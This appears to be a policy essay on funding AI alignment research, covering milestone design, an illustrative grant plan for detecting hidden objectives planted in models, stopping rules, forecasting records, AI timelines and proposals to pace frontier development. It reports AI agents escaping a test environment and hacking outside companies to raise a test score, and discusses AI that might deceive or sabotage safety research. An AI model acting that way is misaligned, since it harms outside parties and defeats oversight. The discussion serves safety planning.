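The deadline for a capability-linked milestone moves when AI progress speeds up or slows down, but the funder has to leave time for the work. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and has to be ready before AI agents can complete tasks that take a human expert a month. At METR's estimated doubling time of 129 days, the length of task that AI can complete grows about fourfold in nine months, so work has to start when agents can complete tasks that take an expert about a quarter of a month. If the doubling time were 104 days, the fast end of METR's range, work would have to start at about a sixth of a month.

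A milestone that depends on AI reaching a set threshold is a good way to decide when a safeguard is due but a poor basis for paying the team, since another company's breakthrough could suddenly bring the deadline forward. It also needs a named outsider to announce when AI has reached the threshold. Hammond notes that safety rules based on the computing power used to train a model have a related problem, because the threshold has to be lowered when someone finds a more efficient way to train.

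Prizes let a funder pay for a result without choosing who will produce it, but they work badly for teams without money of their own. A laboratory with a one-in-five chance of winning $2 million should spend no more than $400,000 trying. That may be enough for a mathematical proof, particularly now that AI systems can make many cheap attempts and a small program can check each one. It is far too little for a team that has to train large models. Organizations already use prizes and bounties to get safety tests built, including the Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition and a British bounty program for new evaluations, both of which Open Philanthropy recommended to its applicants.

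Hammond suggests using focused research organizations for the most tractable alignment problems. Interest in funding whole organizations has grown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says Caleb Watney's X-Labs proposal inspired a billion-dollar program at the National Science Foundation. Another author in the same IFP collection won grants to explore founding a nonprofit that would remove a common class of security flaw from open-source software. That problem suits a focused research organization well because such flaws are clearly defined and the team can count how many remain.

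### An illustrative plan: finding planted objectives

The following plan is an illustration. No funder has adopted it, and the budget and pass marks are examples.

A team thinks it has a method for finding hidden objectives planted in a model, as in Anthropic's auditing exercise. A funder offers up to $6 million over 30 months, in three stages. An outside grader, such as a government institute or an independent testing organization, builds the test models and keeps the answers secret. The funder pays the grader a fixed fee under a separate contract, whatever the result. The team scores a find only if the grader judges that its description of the objective matches one written before the test. Half the models have no planted objective.

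| Stage | Due | Budget | Test models | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | $1 million | 10 planted, 10 clean | At least 7 found, at most 1 false alarm |
| 2 | Month 18 | $2 million | 50 planted in several different ways, 50 clean | At least 35 found, at most 5 false alarms |
| 3 | Month 30 | $3 million | 50 planted by people who know the method and try to defeat it, 50 clean | At least 25 found, at most 5 false alarms |

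A small test can pass a weak method or fail a good one by chance, so the pass marks have to allow for this. If each model is an independent trial, a good method that finds 80% of planted objectives and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models passes the first stage about 80% of the time. The plan therefore allows one retest on new models, which raises the good method's chance to 96%. A weak method that finds only half the objectives has a 29% chance of passing with the retest. The good method then passes the larger second stage about 93% of the time, and the weak one less than 1%.

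Under the contract, the project ends if the team fails the first stage twice or the second stage once. It also ends if a comparison team using only existing tools does just as well on the second-stage models, because the new method would then add nothing. In any of these cases, the funder pays $500,000 to cover about six months of salaries while the team publishes what went wrong and plans its next project. This payment keeps some of the protection that encourages people to try risky methods.

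Stopping early saves a good deal of money. If the team has an even chance of passing each of the first two stages, the expected cost is

$1 million + (0.5 × $2 million) + (0.25 × $3 million) + (0.75 × $0.5 million) ≈ $3.1 million,

about half the full budget. The grader's fee and any retest would add to this.

A pass would support only a limited claim. Finding 35 of 50 planted objectives is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous objective, and the method catches 70% of them but also flags 10% of clean models. Of every 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 90, so most of its alarms would be false. Of the 840 models it cleared, 30 would have a dangerous objective. The tool would be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a company could not rely on it alone to approve a release.

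The third stage lets opponents study the method, but it still can't show whether the method would find an objective that arose by accident. The grader would also have to build new models for each test.

### Infrastructure, known methods and new ideas

Milestones suit infrastructure and measurement best. A funder can specify a collection of test models, a tool for checking proofs or a secure computing center in advance, and other researchers need to know when they can use it. Calendar dates and focused research organizations both suit this kind of work. The final milestone should require that outside teams have used the product to do something they could not do before, since user counts like the Human Brain Project's are weak evidence of a product's value.

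A funder can use a few go/no-go tests, like those in the illustrative plan, to improve a known method. Researchers need an agreed way to score the method, an outside grader and a pass mark that existing tools can't meet. Where these are missing, the funder should pay for building the test first. If developers will need the method before AI reaches a certain capability level, its deadline can depend on that level. The funder only has to believe that a high score means the method does one useful thing better than before, not that a model is aligned.

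Funders should not make payment depend on results when they are looking for new ideas. They should choose people carefully, fund them for several years, and hold reviews that offer advice without threatening the next payment. But the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years, and alignment researchers may not have that long. At the current pace METR measures, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 14 times in five years. Open Philanthropy answers that AI may take longer to become dangerous than some expect, or society may choose to slow it down. If neither happens, AI assistants may speed up fundamental research. Long grants are still a gamble, but short milestones can't remove it, because they only replace long searches with work whose results people can already predict.

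Some current grants fit these distinctions better than others. Resolution's grant gives its researchers the freedom a search needs, although its $108 million base is a large commitment to make before seeing results. AI Forge's 12-month awards should work for building benchmarks and testbeds, but they are a poor fit for its first challenge, a broadly applicable science of what causes a model's behavior, which nobody is likely to finish in a year. The Alignment Project applies the same reporting rules to all 60 teams, from those building and testing AI systems to economists borrowing ideas from another field. Its institute already agrees a separate reporting schedule with each team, so it could give the economists more time without changing the program.

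## What should alignment funders do when progress lags?

Even a team with a well-designed alignment grant will miss some milestones, and the funder then has to choose between waiting, changing the work and stopping. The choice depends on why the team missed the milestone and how much the miss should lower confidence in the approach. Funders also have to watch how fast AI capabilities are advancing, because a project can meet every deadline and still finish too late.

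### Finding the cause

Most missed milestones come from a bad target, weak execution, too few resources, a wrong approach or a change in the environment. Each cause leaves different evidence and calls for a different response.

| Cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few resources | The team received less money, staff or computing power than the plan assumed | Supply what is missing and move the date, or cut the goal to fit |
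| Weak execution | Resources arrived, but the team ran the planned experiments late, badly or not at all | Offer help, change the leadership or give the work to another team |
| Bad target | Outsiders find the results useful although the team missed the number | Rewrite the target with an outsider's agreement |
| Wrong approach | The team ran the experiments well, and the results contradicted its predictions | Stop or redirect the work, and keep the good people |
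| Changed environment | An assumption in the original plan is no longer true | Make a new plan, even if the team is on schedule |

When progress lags, the best first step is to check whether the team received the resources its plan assumed, because a funder can do this in an afternoon. A team that received a third of its planned chips hasn't really tested its approach.

Weak execution and a wrong approach are hard to tell apart, since both produce late or disappointing results. Funders can ask the team how it would use another six months. A slow team can usually list the remaining steps, while a team with a wrong approach is often looking for a new idea. A second team working on the same approach gives better evidence. If two competent teams fail in the same way, the approach is probably at fault.

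If a team blames the target for a miss, the funder can check whether the team objected to the target beforehand. If the team blames the environment, it should be able to point to the assumption that failed, as ARIA did.

When a missed milestone has several causes, the funder should look for one that would have caused the miss by itself, because more chips won't help if the approach doesn't work.

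### How much should a miss lower the odds?

Suppose a funder gives an approach a 30% chance of working. Research is unpredictable, so a team with a working approach would still miss the first milestone 40% of the time. A team with a failing approach would miss it 90% of the time. After a miss, the chance that the approach works is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%.

Suppose the milestone is so ambitious that a team with a working approach would miss it 80% of the time. After a miss, the chance that the team's approach works falls only to 28%, because almost every team misses.

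| | A working approach misses 40% of the time | A working approach misses 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before the milestone | 30% | 30% |
| Chance after a miss | 16% | 28% |
| Chance after meeting it | 72% | 46% |

If misses were independent, the team would have to miss seven ambitious milestones in a row to lower the funder's estimate as much as one miss of the easier milestone does.

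A fall in the chance of success from 30% to 16% matters if it changes the funder's decision. Suppose finishing the project would cost another $2 million and a working method would be worth $10 million to the funder. Continuing then makes sense if the chance of success is above 20%. Missing the easier milestone lowers the chance to 16%, so the funder should stop. Missing the ambitious one leaves it above 20%, so the funder would continue whether or not the project met that milestone.

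The easier milestone is worth $300,000 in this example. The team misses it 75% of the time, and each miss saves the funder from spending $2 million on a prospect worth $1.6 million. If the test costs more than $300,000, the funder should skip it. As a test of an approach, a milestone is worth setting only if missing it would change the funder's decision. The ambitious milestone could meet this condition under a different plan. If the funder intended to double the budget of any project with at least a 40% chance of success, a miss would cancel the increase.

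The reason for the miss affects these numbers. If the team's chips arrived six months late, even a working approach might have missed 85% of the time, and the miss would lower the chance that the approach works only to 29%. The team can also use this reasoning to argue for more money, because persuading the funder that the milestone was much harder than it looked raises the estimate from 16% to 28%. The funder should therefore write down the 40% and 90% estimates before the work starts, along with the resources they assume.

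### Stopping rules and money already spent

A stopping rule is an agreement, made before the project begins, about what result will end it. It should specify the test, the date, the person who decides and what happens to the staff. It should also cover predictable reasons for falling short. If the funder delivers the computing power late, for example, the deadline can move by the same number of days.

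The recoveries at ARPA-E suggest that ending a project at its first missed milestone is usually too strict. A rule could allow one extension of fixed length, after which the project ends unless an outside reviewer gives written reasons for continuing. The people who want more money then have to make the case for it, and ending a project no longer depends on a director confronting the team, which the director may put off.

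Money already spent makes stopping harder. Suppose the funder in the example had spent $4 million before the project missed its milestone. Continuing would still cost $2 million for a prospect worth $1.6 million, and the $4 million is gone either way. But people who have defended a project for years will feel that stopping wastes the money already spent.

Past spending can legitimately matter if it paid for something that makes the remaining work cheaper. The National Ignition Facility's laser already existed in 2012, so another year of experiments cost far less than building a new machine. In the example, the $2 million needed to finish already reflects whatever the first $4 million achieved, so counting the earlier money again would be a mistake.

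A cap on total funding, set at the start, limits the loss from repeated small extensions, which are the most tempting to grant. If a team says that $500,000 will finish the job, paying looks reasonable even at a 16% chance of success. But the team may make the same request six months later and again after that, and a funder who agrees each time could spend far more than the project was worth.

Changing program directors made no apparent difference to how often ARPA-E projects ended early, so it is no substitute for a written rule.

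### Writing forecasts down

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff wanted to state the predictions behind their decisions explicitly and check the accuracy of those predictions later. For example, a grant investigator might write that a team had a 70% chance of reaching its first milestone within a year.

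In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reviewed the results. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it fails, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

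Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Untrained participants in their first year at the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did about as well, with 0.21.

The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. The exception was forecasts of 90% or more, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though staff had scored just eight of them. The larger weakness was in separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones, where the organization scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, without gathering much evidence.

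The true record may be worse, because forecasters usually scored their own forecasts and could have chosen easy questions or judged unclear outcomes generously. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, many of them on grants that might still be renewed. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, later examined 198 of its own forecasts whose outcomes were known. It called its score reasonable but thought it had much more to do before forecasting became useful.

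These results are a reason for caution about the 30% starting estimate in the worked example. With the same milestone and the same 20% cutoff, a funder who started at 36% or higher would continue after a miss. Few grantmakers can tell a 30% prospect from a 36% one. When a small change in the starting estimate reverses the decision, the funder should get more evidence before acting, perhaps by paying for one more cheap experiment.

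Even rough forecasts help, because they make it harder to misremember what one expected. A funder can record three numbers for each large grant: the chance that the approach works, the chance of missing the next milestone if it works, and the chance of missing it if it doesn't. Phrases such as Anthropic's "moderate confidence" are less useful, because nobody can score them against the outcome.

Outside reviewers should score the forecasts and help diagnose the misses. They need the raw results and a fee that doesn't depend on their verdict. Given the ignition program's experience with outside experts, a funder should trust reviewers' judgment of the next milestone more than their judgment of whether an approach will eventually work.

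### On schedule and still behind

Alignment funders need to measure lag against AI capabilities as well as the calendar, because an alignment method that arrives after the systems it was meant for may be useless. By contrast, a genome sequenced two years late is just as useful to most biologists.

Progress in those capabilities has sped up, partly because AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

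Suppose a team needs 18 months to build a safeguard against a dangerous AI ability, and the funder expects AI to reach that ability in 24 months. Six months into the project, the pace of AI progress changes.

| Speed of AI progress after month 6 | Ability arrives | Safeguard ready in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Month 24 | 6 months early |
| 1.3 times as fast | Month 20 | 2 months early |
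| Twice as fast | Month 15 | 3 months late |
| 3 times as fast | Month 12 | 6 months late |

The team meets all its milestones in every row. A funder who reviews only the team's reports would see no problem, so each review should also include an updated estimate of when developers will need the safeguard. Capability-linked milestones include this estimate, but the funder still has to decide what to do when the new deadline is too early for the team to meet.

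These estimates are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, now all expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A few months earlier, even the most aggressive forecaster among them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their forecasts may move again, in either direction.

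The pace of AI progress has surprised funders too. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the chief executive admits that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted events much more accurately. For several years the executive had expected, on some level, that progress would slow, but it hadn't.

Faster AI progress also helps some alignment research. The same letter reports that better AI had made experimental safety work more tractable, and that by early 2025 the main shortages were of money and people.

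### Moving to work that pays off sooner

The simplest response to a shorter deadline is to fund projects that finish sooner. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams have both made a similar change.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues for going much further. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 without a slowdown, and that most people in nontechnical AI safety work are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. For technical researchers outside the companies, Jurkovic recommends measuring AI progress and how companies use their computing power, and investigating incidents and signs of misalignment. Jurkovic also thinks some people should still work on aligning the first automated researchers in case superintelligence comes soon.

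How much money funders should shift from long projects to short ones depends on the chance that the long ones will finish too late. Suppose a four-year project is worthless if dangerous AI arrives first, while a one-year project keeps its value either way. If the chance of an early arrival is 50%, the four-year project deserves the same money only if it would be worth twice as much when finished in time. At 80%, it would have to be worth five times as much. Some four-year projects would still qualify, since a method that worked on superintelligent systems would be worth far more than a slightly better monitor.

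If every funder shifts to short-timeline work at once, nobody will be doing the long-term work if the forecasts are wrong. Coefficient Giving spreads its funding across different possible futures and has a separate team planning for short timelines, which is a reasonable hedge for a large funder. A small funder can specialize if it knows what the others are funding.

### Paying AI systems to do the research

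A funder can also try to speed up alignment research along with AI. This means paying for computing power so that AI systems can write code, run experiments and search for flaws while people choose the questions and check the answers. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. But its chief executive warns that a good theoretical paper on using AI labor for safety is a long way from a funding plan.

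The parts that people still do limit the gain. If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 40% at their old speed, the whole project runs

1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 10) ≈ 2.2 times as fast.

That would only just keep pace if AI progress doubled in speed. Even if the AI's share took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast. The best way to go faster is to reduce the human share, which is mostly judging whether results are right. Funding better ways to check AI-written research may therefore help more than funding extra chips.

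Checking also matters because the AI system may itself be misaligned, and could deliberately produce research that looks sound but misses a flaw. Automation is safest where a proof checker or a held-out test can grade the result, as with Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks. It is riskiest for open-ended questions about whether a method will work on smarter systems, which are the questions funders most need answered.

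### Buying time

If alignment research can't go fast enough, the remaining option is to slow capabilities development. A week before the best-known call for a slowdown, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying OpenAI might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

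On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the first signers, who included senior executives. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints their reasoning that society may need more time, but every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, so they all race even if they would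 all prefer a slower pace.

Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explained that the idea had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time, when models were too weak to show the problems that mattered. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

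In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The limit is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI brings great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely.

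Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

### Objections to the waiting period

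Many critics think the wait is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

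In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer.

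The estimates come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. They also depend on the previous model being nearly as good for research as the new one. If a new model were a large improvement, waiting would hurt the company more and delay progress further. For scale, METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete roughly doubles every 126 days.

A delay of that size could still matter to a particular project. In the example above, the safeguard arrived three months late when AI progress doubled in speed. If the dangerous ability were delayed by four months, the team would finish in time. If AI progress tripled in speed, the team would still be two months late even with that delay.

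Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei seems to think that a slowdown in the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland expects reducing the risk that much to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an early pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Both take competition with China seriously, but Amodei would rather stay ahead than end the race by agreement.

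Others want a halt. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near a cliff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raised the lower speed to 85 after seeing the 14-day commitment. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

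The opposite objection is that the law would protect the companies asking for it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calling the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of small custom models cannot. His objection is serious if a law applied audits and risk assessments widely, but it is weaker against the waiting period, which would cover only models much more capable than earlier ones. Safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

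The case for relying on a slowdown is weakest politically, and a funder who counts on one may not get it. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law, and the companies had signed only a voluntary agreement at the White House.

Funders can still improve the chances of a delay by paying for the tools that the July signers asked for, such as ways to measure how much computing power a company spends on AI research or to verify that it is observing a waiting period. Like other infrastructure, these tools can be funded through dated milestones. Advocacy is harder to fund because governments and many charities face limits on lobbying, and its results are difficult to credit to any one grant. A delay helps alignment only if researchers use the extra time, so funders who pay for pacing also need to keep funding alignment research.
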